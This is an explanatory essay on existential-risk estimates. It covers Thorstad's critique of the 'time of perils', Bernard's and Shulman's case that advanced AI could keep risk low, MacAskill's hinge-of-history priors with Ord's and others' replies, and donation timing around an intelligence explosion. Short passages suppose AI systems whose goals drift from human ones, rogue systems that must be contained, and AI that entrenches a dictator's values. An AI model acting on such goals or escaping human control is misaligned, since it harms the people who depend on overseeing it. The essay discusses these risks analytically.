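*High risk, low reward* objects that nobody has explained how such changes would reduce the risk so much. The risk would have to fall from 20% to 0.01% per century, a 2,000-fold reduction, to reach the last column of the table. Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and official representatives of future generations have helped with climate policy, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

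On unity, he reasons that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A single world state would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of those countries does now, so reducing existential risk would be at most twenty times as important to it. This argument leaves out the danger that comes from rivalry between countries. A united world would have no foreign enemy to arm against, so unity might reduce the risk of nuclear war by far more than a factor of twenty. It would help less against a laboratory accident or a lone attacker.

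Many people who expect a lasting fall in risk base their argument on advanced AI. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he thinks it raises questions too difficult for one paper. The EA Forum entry quotes Shulman's view that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, and advanced technology to protect neutral countries from the effects of a nuclear war.

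AI would make this safety last. Once trustworthy AI systems ran most of the economy and the armed forces, a rogue system would be vastly outnumbered and have no spare resources to grow with. Rival states could jointly build and inspect AI systems that enforced treaties against weapons of mass destruction, possibly for billions of years. Shulman thinks the chance of reaching such stability is above 50%.

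Bernard lists what would have to be true for AI to keep the risk low:

- AI that shares human goals is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop AI systems that do not share those goals.
- Its own goals never drift away from human ones.
- Nobody with harmful aims ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

He has doubts about all five. AI might speed up arms races and make a war between great powers harder to prevent. People might also have to give up important freedoms in exchange for protection.

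Bernard's full argument has 18 premises, because he also asks whether the future would be good and how much future lives matter. If each premise independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be 0.56%. He warns that some premises may be unnecessary and that the premises are not really independent.

His low figure for the whole argument is not an estimate of how likely the risk is to fall. If each of the five premises about a lasting fall has the same 75% probability, there is a 24% chance that all of them hold. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. These calculations treat the premises as independent. The true probability could be higher, because an AI system that can prevent engineered pandemics is probably also better at stopping rogue AI.

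If AI ends the time of perils, people first have to get through the transition that Ord considers the greatest danger of this century. The transition risk would be high before the state risk became very low, and success would depend on building the first systems safely and keeping control of them afterwards.

### Would a lasting fall be surprising?

Some of Thorstad's critics object to his starting assumption that risk is constant. They argue that a growing civilisation should become harder to destroy because a catastrophe has to reach everyone. This is true if extinction requires many groups to fail separately. But greater numbers, like space settlements, give little protection against a disaster that reaches every group at once. If one person can cause such a disaster, growth makes humanity more vulnerable, because a larger population contains more people who could do it.

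Critics also reply that every other account of a high present risk is surprising too. Humanity's long survival rules out a risk of 20% per century throughout its history, so anyone who accepts a high figure for this century must believe that the risk has recently jumped. The risk could then stay high for many centuries or fall again, and it is not obvious why it should normally stay high. Someone who catches a dangerous infection usually dies or recovers, rather than facing the same high risk of death for decades.

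The risk might instead swing up and down or keep rising with technology. If large changes are rare, the present level might last a long time. An eventual fall is also not enough for the pessimist, who needs a large one soon.

However, risk need not fall below its old level. Ord puts natural risk at 0.01% per century, the figure in the last column of Thorstad's table. If technology could remove the dangers it has created, leaving only natural risk after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160v.

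In another argument, someone goes to sleep today and wakes in the 41st century. Even before looking around, they should probably expect the world to be less dangerous than it was in the 21st, because humanity has survived. If the risk had stayed at 20% per century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries would have been 1.2%. If it had fallen almost to zero after two centuries, the chance would have been 64%, about 55 times as high. But people alive today do not have the evidence of that survival, so the example does not show that a fall is likely.

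Even a small chance that the risk will fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v on average, and almost all of that comes from the less likely case. If the chance of a fall is only 1%, the same cut is worth 1.7v. Shulman compares this with the climate economist Martin Weitzman's result that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods.

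Bernard warns that this reasoning requires people to let small probabilities of enormous value guide their decisions. Some will reject that, especially if the probability is tiny. At 1 in 100,000, the possibility of a fall adds only 0.0016v to the 0.1v the programme is worth if the danger is permanent, so Thorstad's pessimistic result hardly changes. But Thorstad's objections to space settlement and wisdom do not justify a probability that low, because they do not cover AI. The doubts about AI are reasons to be uncertain whether the danger will last, not to be nearly certain that it will.

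## Is a high risk now the same as living at an influential time?

A hazard rate measures how likely a catastrophe is, not whether anyone can prevent one, so a high rate today doesn't by itself make the present an influential time. Still, people who think the rate is high often conclude that nobody will ever have a better chance to shape the future. Parfit called the present the "hinge of history" partly because he thought it so dangerous.

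### What makes a time influential?

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He excludes investment (saving money or recruiting more altruists) so that he can compare acting now with saving for later.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, offers a test for comparing two dates. If each date had an altruist who cared about the long-run future and had to spend any gift at once, the more influential date would be the one to which you would rather send the gift. MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

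The expected good done by spending to prevent a catastrophe is roughly Δ × V, where Δ is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe and V is the value at stake. The hazard rate only sets a maximum for Δ, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. Suppose a billion dollars removes 0.001 percentage points of risk in a century with a 10% risk, and 0.1 percentage points in a century with a 1% risk. If the value at stake is the same in both, the safer century is a hundred times as influential.

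The size of Δ depends on whether anyone can change the outcome, what they know and how many others are already trying. In the discussion below his post, MacAskill says influence rises with knowledge and with the number and importance of turning points people can affect. It falls as the population grows, as others spend more on the same aims, and as it becomes more likely that the future is already settled. Influence is zero if there are no turning points or people have no idea how to affect them.

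MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential. By contrast, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they kept quiet, because influence depends on the good a person could do rather than the good they did. Influence also depends on who the person is, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic lacks most of the opportunities open to a rich donor.

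It is less clear whose beliefs should decide how much good a past person could have done. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities, but then the hunter-gatherer's ignorance makes no difference. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, suggests imagining that people in the past were trying to do as much good as possible, then using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge the result. For example, a well-meaning European in 1600 might have paid for witch trials, so a gift to that person could have done harm.

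### High risk with little influence, and the reverse

| Hazard rate | Influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A nuclear standoff that a few well-placed people could make much safer |
| High | Low | An asteroid on course for the Earth that nobody can deflect |
| Low | High | A cheap chance to prevent a danger that will arrive in fifty years |
| Low | Low | Europe in 1600, when the dangers were natural and nobody understood them |

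Prehistory may offer a real case of high risk with little influence. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that the most influential times were when humanity had shrunk to perhaps 2,000 people, though researchers dispute whether this ever happened. Extinction would have been a serious danger, and one person's actions might have decided whether the group survived. But the commenter then noted that someone who cared about the distant future would have helped to hunt the same bison as neighbours who were merely hungry, so caring about the future would have changed almost nothing.

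Another commenter described a world in which the only dangers are asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody could do anything about them before the twentieth century, and settlements in space will protect humanity anyway after the twenty-first. The hazard rate is always tiny, but only people living in those two centuries can reduce it. Their influence still falls as they make progress. MacAskill reports that astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95% of those more than 1 kilometre across, so another telescope would now reduce risk by less than the early ones did.

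Early work on AI may be the best example of influence at a time of low risk. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalls attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. No AI system at the time could have caused an existential catastrophe, and he found the discussions "pie-in-the-sky". He now says he was wrong, because the work has enormously influenced how people talk about AI. It is harder to tell whether the work has made AI safer.

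A high risk today does not by itself make the present the most influential time, even if people can reduce that risk. MacAskill points out that a later period may matter more if the risk will be higher then. And if the risk will stay high for ever, as in Thorstad's model, there is little future to protect.

### Influence without extinction

People could also shape the distant future even if there were no danger of extinction. MacAskill describes a "value lock-in", in which a new technology lets whoever is in charge keep their values in force indefinitely. The technology usually suggested is AI more intelligent than any human.

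A lock-in that wasted most of humanity's prospects would be an existential catastrophe. But suppose the choice is between one permanent order that achieves 60% of what humanity could achieve and another that achieves 90%. Neither loses most of humanity's prospects, so the existential risk is zero. Someone who made the better order one percentage point more likely would still add, in expectation, 0.3% of everything humanity could achieve.

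One commenter asked why rulers have never locked in their values, even though they have long had propaganda and terror, and answered that dictators die and their subordinates never fully share their aims. AI systems that carried out a dictator's wishes faithfully and lasted indefinitely could remove both obstacles. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring, and argues that people cannot always leave such problems for later AI systems to solve.

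MacAskill's 2019 post also lists other times when people may have had lasting influence of this kind, including the founding of the world religions and the writing of the American constitution. John Adams believed that the new American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". A future example might be the first settlement of other solar systems. If governments auctioned those systems and most bidders cared little about returns centuries away, a few patient buyers could gain enormous influence cheaply. In the Louisiana Purchase, the United States paid only $15 million for what is now nearly a quarter of its territory.

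### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time ever, partly because he gives the idea a very low prior. He also argues that influence has increased over history, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so people in the future will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's clearest comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who did not know about most of the existential risks of the time and could not have reduced them anyway. They might have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Most important for MacAskill, they would probably have accepted slavery, torture and the persecution of heretics. He thinks we should prefer that this European had passed the money on to us.

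MacAskill accepts that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less one-sided, because people could already have known about some dangers from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of future populations seriously only after 1984. We still know little about how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how large a disaster humanity could survive, or how to forecast more than a few years ahead. MacAskill expects our descendants to find our ignorance as striking as we find the ignorance of people in 1600. He does not think people should save for ever, since learning will slow down and each generation has less of the future left to influence.

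Carl Shulman replied in a comment on the 2019 post that several other factors, including population, strongly favour earlier times. If humanity spreads across the galaxies, there may be billions of times as many people as today, and each will control a far smaller share of resources. If turning points are about as likely in that era as in ours, each person's share of influence will also be far smaller.

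This argument needs another commenter's qualification that a small population increases influence only if much larger ones follow it. If every generation in history were a tenth the size, each person would control ten times as large a share of the world, but there would be a tenth as many people to benefit.

Shulman's second factor is pre-emption, the chance that extinction or a lock-in settles the future before a later generation can act. If this has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 37% chance that the future is still open after a thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance after ten thousand. Money saved for ten thousand years would almost certainly come too late to affect the outcome.

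A person's influence also depends on how many others are working on the same problem. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than most global health programmes can do today, when the field is more crowded. Similarly, helping to found a field such as AI safety achieves more than later making it 1% larger. Shulman thinks 1960 may well have been a much better time than the present to reduce long-run risk directly. Alan Turing and other pioneers had already discussed machines more intelligent than people, and many scientists feared biological weapons, but hardly anyone was working on either danger with the long-run future in mind.

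Crowding also weakens MacAskill's argument from knowledge. If future people know how to protect humanity and nearly all of them want to do it, one more donor will add little. In his reply, MacAskill agreed that the best time would be when people know a lot but few care about the long-run future. He also accepted that a small population tends to raise influence, but said it cannot make up for a complete lack of knowledge. For example, if people can do no better than chance until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time will have a vast population.

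MacAskill seems right about 1600, when people knew so little that the lack of competition hardly helped them. His case is much weaker from 1960 onwards. Influence may rise while people are learning what the dangers are, then fall as others join in and events close off options. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say when influence peaks.

The disagreement also depends on what counts as direct work rather than investment. Shulman thinks an altruist in 1600 should have supported the growth of science and the Enlightenment. If that support was investment, it doesn't make 1600 any more influential, but if it was direct work, 1600 might have been a very influential time. Mogensen objects that MacAskill doesn't clearly distinguish the two. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, but lists shaping a society's values through religion as a possible way for people in 1600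 to have had direct influence.

Even a clear upward trend would not by itself favour saving. Mogensen imagines a case in which the good people can do by investing has always risen in step with the good they can do directly. Investing and acting directly would then be equally good today. This could happen if savers' losses, or misuse of the money by their heirs, cancelled out the growth in influence and financial returns.

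### Acting now or saving for later

One commenter on MacAskill's post gave the example of a 1% risk of extinction this century and a 10% risk in the next. The chance of surviving both centuries is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%.

| What people do | Chance of surviving both centuries | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.10% | – |
| Cut this century's risk from 1% to 0 | 90.00% | 0.90 |
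| Cut next century's risk from 10% to 9% | 90.09% | 0.99 |
| Halve this century's risk | 89.55% | 0.45 |
| Halve next century's risk | 94.05% | 4.95 |

The next century's risk is 10%, ten times this century's 1%, but removing one percentage point of it is worth only a tenth more than removing one point now. Removing a point now helps only if humanity also survives the later 10% risk, while removing a point later helps only if humanity first survives the present 1% risk. If the same money would remove twice as many points now as later, spending it now does more good.

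But the same sum may not remove the same number of percentage points in each century, since the first point of a 10% risk is probably easier to remove than the whole of a 1% risk. A programme that can halve the risk in either century does eleven times as much good in the next century as in this one.

People can also start work now on the next century's risk. Cutting that risk from 10% to 9% is worth 0.99 points whether the work happens now or later. A defence that takes forty years to develop must be funded long before the danger arrives, but early work may be wasted if nobody yet knows what form the danger will take. MacAskill illustrates the value of waiting with a donor who has a 60% chance of choosing well and could pass the money to someone with an 80% chance. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to pass the money on.

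Saved money can also grow. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Its share of the world economy would grow much less, becoming about seven times as large if the return were one percentage point above economic growth.

These figures assume that the fund survives and keeps its purpose. In the discussion of the 2019 post, MacAskill put the yearly chance of losing a small fund below 2%, including the chance that its managers adopt worse aims. A commenter thought this far too optimistic. Limited data on two groups of people suggested that 11% and 18% a year drifted from their original values, and the commenter guessed that charities keep to their founders' values for about a decade after the founders leave. MacAskill replied that donors could write down precise aims, choose their successors carefully and spread the money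 across several countries.

In the two-century example, the yearly chance of loss can reverse the decision between saving and spending now. With a 5% return and a 1% chance of loss each year, a dollar saved for a century grows to about 48 dollars on average. Saving is better unless a dollar removes more than about 53 times as much risk now as it would later. With a 10% chance of loss, the dollar shrinks to about a third of a cent on average, and saving is better only if a dollar will remove at least 260 times as much risk later as it would now.

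Donors need not spend all their money at one time. Shulman points out that if each extra dollar spent at a given time achieves less than the one before, people should spend something even at less influential times. With logarithmic returns, a time with ten times the influence justifies spending ten times as much, but not spending everything. He also sees savings as insurance in case other donors leave an important field, as the MacArthur Foundation did with nuclear peace work. But savings are poor insurance against a nuclear war, which would probably destroy them too. MacAskill also favours a mixture of direct work and saving, though he notes that projects with high fixed costs may need large sums at once.

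### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill has become less sceptical that the present is special. He told 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. One of his reasons is that investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

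MacAskill still doesn't think donors should spend most of their money immediately. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organisation, discuss the case for spending most of it during the intelligence explosion. They think a donor who invests with rapid AI progress in mind could plausibly make 10 to 100 times the original sum. According to Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30 to 50%.

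Much of their disagreement is about crowding. Many future donors already hold stock in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. In Carol N's example, a donor with a billion dollars could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share will be only about 1%. If influence depends on that share, waiting makes the donor much less influential despite the profit. MacAskill answers that money may achieve more by then, because donors will be able to pay for AI systems that do people's work.

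Carol N also argues that new organisations need years to learn what works and earn trust, no matter how much money they receive later. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks the best use of money now is often whatever helps donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time.

The uncertain date makes planning harder. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money will stop mattering after the singularity, when AI transforms the world, and wants to give equal amounts each year until then. Someone who expects it in ten years and gives away a tenth of their original savings each year will have half left if it comes in five.

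Donors also have to consider how likely each arrival date for human-level AI is and how much they could achieve if it were correct. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the expected impact in a given scenario "leverage" and treats it separately from the scenario's probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives within two years. A grant aimed at that case would do three units of good if it happened, while a grant aimed at later arrival would do one unit if AI arrived later. The expected values are 0.6 and 0.8 units, so the donor should still prepare for the later date.

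A commenter replied to Carol N by quoting Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible. He argues that by the time the investments pay off, either humanity will have lost or money for safety will be plentiful. Carol N answered that MacAskill sees more at stake than survival. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he expects donors to have important choices to influence even after the danger of extinction has passed.

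## Do arguments against our being at a special time show that the risk is low?

MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time in history mainly because humanity may last for a vast number of centuries, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the most influential of them. This argument does not depend on any facts about the present. The same reasoning seems to count against high estimates of existential risk, because a century with a one-in-six chance of catastrophe would also be very unusual. But even if we are unlikely to be at the peak, the argument may not make it unlikely that we are in danger.

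### One century in a million

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. That possibility alone adds a million centuries to its expected lifespan. Under a uniform prior, which treats each of a million centuries as equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. People in later centuries have less of the future left to influence, so MacAskill also tries spreading the probability over only the first tenth of history, which gives 1 in 100,000.

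Evidence can raise a low prior. We multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and he counts a factor of 100 as decisive. The case for a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about future events, and he sees no reason to give them thousands of times as much weight as a good trial.

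MacAskill also estimates the Bayes factor directly. People who lived at the hinge would presumably see signs of it, but people at other times might see such signs too. If misleading signs appeared in only one of the past hundred centuries, the chance of seeing them is about 1% and the Bayes factor is 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is cautious, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. If ten of the hundred centuries looked like the hinge, the factor falls to 10. In the later paper, he adds the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China and called the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

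MacAskill finds the hinge claim suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it dealt. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is a much more likely explanation than chance. Similarly, he argues, if our time seems to be the most important ever, the most likely explanation is that we have reasoned badly. We notice present events more easily than past or future ones, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to believe that the risk is high.

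People have also wrongly thought their own time was unexceptional. A commenter on the post noted that the Roman poet Lucretius saw nothing exceptional in the recent inventions of Greece and Rome, and explained them by saying the world was still young. Isaac Newton argued similarly, near the start of the fastest technological change in history. MacAskill replied that such mistakes do not make it likely that we are at the hinge. He is right if the prior is as low as he thinks, so the argument depends mostly on the prior.

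His own credence in the hinge claim is between 0.1% and 1%, a range he calls "very made-up and very unstable".

### A mistake about averages

The 2019 calculation contains an error, which William Kiely pointed out in the comments. MacAskill averaged the possible lifespans of civilisation and then divided 1 by the result. He should have worked out the chance for each possible lifespan and then averaged the chances.

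Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century and a 90% chance that it lasts 1,000 centuries. Its expected lifespan is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives this century about a 1 in 900 chance of being the most influential of those remaining. But if humanity dies out this century, this is the only century remaining, so it is automatically the most influential. The correct chance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. The method also produces probabilities that add up to far more than 1. A trillion years contain ten billion centuries, and if each has a 1 in a million chance of being the most influential, the total is 10,000.

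Another critic worked out what the original assumptions imply about extinction. If the risk, r, is the same in every century and civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries, then

(1 − r)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

The natural logarithm of 0.0001 is −9.21, so r is about 9.21 divided by ten billion, which is 0.00000009%, or roughly 1 in a billion per century. MacAskill himself has put existential risk over the next century at less than 1%, but even a risk of 0.1% would be about a million times higher than r. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about a thousand times as likely as an existential catastrophe would be at that rate.

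The result assumes that every century is equally dangerous, but dropping that assumption helps only a little. If some centuries carry a 0.1% risk and the rest are safe, there can be only about 9,200 dangerous centuries out of ten billion. Anyone who accepts the 0.01% figure and a risk of 0.1% this century must therefore believe that our century is in the most dangerous millionth of all centuries.

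The critic thinks we should use present dangers to estimate how long civilisation will last, because we know more about those dangers than about its lifespan. If nuclear weapons alone carry a risk of 0.1% per century, and that risk never falls, humanity will last about a thousand centuries on average and has practically no chance of lasting a trillion years. Anyone who accepts the 0.1% figure and still has some hope of a very long future has to conclude that the risk will fall.

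### How the argument changed

In March 2020 MacAskill corrected the 2019 post to say that *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior for ours being the most influential is 1/n. He also narrowed the claim to say that we live in the most influential century and have an enormous future ahead of us. He followed this in September with a working paper that counts people instead of centuries, and later published it in *Ethics and Existence*, a book on Parfit's legacy.

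| Version | Claim under discussion | Prior | Implied extinction risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 post | This is the most influential century | 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a billion, if the risk is constant |
| March 2020 correction | This is the most influential century, with an enormous future ahead | 1/n, if civilisation lasts n centuries | None |
| Paper | We are among the million most influential people, out of an astronomical number | 1 in 100 million if 100 trillion people are to come; 1 in a million trillion if a trillion trillion are | None |

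The correction avoids the absurd extinction risk because the corrected prior no longer implies any particular probability of a long future. Suppose humanity will last ten billion centuries if it survives this one. The prior, given survival, is then 1 in ten billion whether the chance of extinction this century is zero or 50%. So we can't infer from a low prior of this kind how likely humanity is to survive the century.

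In the reply published in the journal *Analysis*, Mogensen objects that MacAskill's new version of the claim is about something different. People who call the present the hinge of history, as Parfit did, usually mean that humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version is true only if humanity survives, so anyone who knew it was true could stop worrying about extinction this century.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The same rule about averages then makes the prior far higher. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is about 13 trillion times as high as 1 in a million trillion.

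MacAskill had already accepted Kiely's correction, but he answered that being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a vast one, so people who care about the long-run future should concentrate on the cases in which that future is vast. Kiely replied that the size of the future may depend on what people do now. If a generation fails to deal with a danger and dies out, few people will ever have lived, even though that generation could have made the future vast. This is a good reply, because preventing extinction matters most to people who care about the long-run future.

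### Ord's alternative prior

Ord thinks MacAskill should not have used a uniform prior. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and either would prevent later turning points. If every century has the same chance of such an event, provided none has happened yet, the event is more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one.

Nobody knows what that chance is, so Ord uses Laplace's rule, as in the toy model of Bostrom's urn. The rule starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Ord slightly prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1 and makes the chance 1/(2n + 2).

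*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chances are roughly 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. But Ord prefers to measure history by lives rather than years. He estimates that a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the next century a large part of human history. A commenter went further and counted years of life lived.

| Time counted in | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
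|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Lives | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |
| Years of life | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 |

A Bayes factor of just over 2 is enough to raise a probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. MacAskill himself estimates that a single decent trial provides a larger factor than that.

MacAskill noticed, however, that Ord was estimating the chance that some decisive event happens this century, while he himself was estimating the chance that this century is the most influential. Ord replied that if humanity is going to end next century, it is no longer surprising if this century or the next is the most influential, though he accepted that this also depends on whether anyone can affect the outcome.

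Ord's figures are therefore closer to estimates of risk. If the decisive event were always extinction, 1 in 20 per century would be a hazard rate of about 0.05% a year, and 1 in 2,000 would be about 0.0005%. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from counting lives instead of centuries.

### Objections and answers

MacAskill objects that the answer also depends on when the count begins, as it did in the urn model. If we start with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, instead of with *Homo sapiens*, the chance under Laplace's rule falls from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Ord replies that the starting date matters much less if we count lives, because populations were so small for so long.

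Another objection is that the probabilities don't add up to one. Imagine that only three people will ever live. Under Laplace's rule, their chances are

½ + (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅔ × ¼) = ¾

The missing quarter is the chance that the event doesn't happen in any of their lifetimes. A lock-in or an extinction caused by some disaster might not happen in that time, but one of the three has to be the most influential. MacAskill adds that under this rule the first person ever to live would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.

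Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for such titles when the total population is known. He would use it when nobody knows how many people will live, or when one event rules out later ones.

MacAskill also worried that the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of fascist values, a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of any values at all, which can't all be right. Ord suggested first estimating how long it would take for each event to have an even chance of happening, and then using the rule only to lower the event's estimated probability as time passes without it happening. This solves the problem, but we then can't work out how likely an event is from the rule alone.

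The most serious difficulty is that the event should have happened already. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it, and Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior". MacAskill suggested that going so long without the event should move us strongly towards priors on which it is rare.

The effect can be large. If someone starts by giving equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a fixed chance of 1 in a million per century, then after 2,000 quiet centuries the fixed chance is about 2,000 times as probable as Laplace's rule. The combined chance for the next century falls to about 1 in 800,000. Ord agreed that weighing priors in this way could reduce or remove his disagreement with MacAskill.

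Yet the calculation works only if the hazard has been constant. As with the bounds from humanity's survival, 2,000 quiet centuries limit the average hazard but are very weak evidence about the hazard since 1945. Neither Laplace's rule nor the fixed chance allows for a hazard that jumped when people invented nuclear weapons.

Ord describes his exact formula as an illustration. His main point is that the prior should decline over time. MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he thinks Ord's formula goes too far. Another commenter averaged several simple patterns, in which influence rises, falls, peaks or stays level. After accounting for the fact that causes come before their effects, the commenter put the chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries at about 2%, or about 0.2% per century, which is within MacAskill's range.

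Ord also objected that the original argument "proves too much", because it seems to rule out both extinction and a lock-in next century almost regardless of the evidence. The March 2020 correction answers this objection for extinction but not for lock-in, since a vast population could live for billions of years under values fixed this century. MacAskill accepts this consequence, and says that anyone who finds the hinge claim too hard to believe must also reject the view, which he associates with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligent AI will decide the entire future. A low prior therefore counts against one kind of existential catastrophe, a permanent bad order with an enormous population.

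### Most of the surprise is in being early

If a trillion trillion people are still to come, we are among roughly the first 100 billion. A person picked at random from all of history would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of living so early. If the million most influential people all live in that first group, someone who already knew they were in it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. So thirteen of the eighteen factors of ten in MacAskill's lowest prior come from being early, and only five come from being influential.

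One critic makes the same point about centuries. If about a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as living this early. Knowing that we are early also makes great influence less surprising, because early populations are small and vulnerable, whereas a civilisation spread among distant stars would be very hard to destroy.

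MacAskill prefers to start with a low prior and raise it on the evidence that we are early, that humanity lives on one planet, and that its economy is growing unusually fast. He considers growth the strongest evidence of the three. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow long before then. He argues that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as us. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that gives each a 0.1% chance, the lower end of his range. But as he says, fast growth gives no reason to pick this century over others in the next few millennia.

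Another critic objected to the size of this adjustment. Getting from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000, a thousand times what MacAskill calls decisive, and the evidence for it is as informal as the arguments about AI or engineered pandemics. If informal arguments can justify an adjustment that large, it's unclear why an argument about a particular danger couldn't supply the further factor of about 100 needed to reach 10%. The same evidence would raise MacAskill's other starting point, 1 in a million trillion, only to 1 in 10 trillion. Because the two starting points differ by a factor of ten billion, a stable answer near 0.1% has to come from overall judgement rather than the calculation.

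MacAskill's view of the past has a similar problem. At least 100 billion people have lived, so Mogensen calculates that the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill nevertheless believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, because he has compared their knowledge and abilities with those of people in 1600. He lets evidence about particular times outweigh a very low prior, and people who estimate the risk from a particular weapon can do the same.

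We can also avoid the coincidence of being so early by concluding that few people will come after us. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. Suppose we think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. A random person has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion in the smaller population, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance in the larger one. Our early position then favours the smaller population by 1,000 to 1.

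Doubting that we are special can lead to a prediction of early extinction. In the physicist Richard Gott's version of the argument, there is an even chance that fewer people will come after us than have already lived. At about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion people would take under 800 years, which corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 0.09% a year.

The self-indication assumption cancels this result. It gives 1,000 times as much initial weight to the population that is 1,000 times larger, so the odds return to even. MacAskill accepts that assumption, but philosophers disagree about it, as they do about the anthropic shadow. We can't get a reliable estimate of extinction risk, high or low, from our place in the order of births.

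The 2019 post mentions one more explanation, that we are living in a simulation of a crucial period. A commenter gave this a prior of 10%, compared with 1% for misleading arguments and 0.1% for the hinge claim. If all three would make the present look equally special, their probabilities become 90%, 9% and 0.9%. These keep the same proportions as the priors, so they are only as reliable as the commenter's guesses. MacAskill would sooner conclude that some of the arguments for the hinge claim are weak.

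### A peak that lies ahead

We can infer little about a curve's height elsewhere from its highest point. The table below shows four invented futures in which humanity is safe after the next century.

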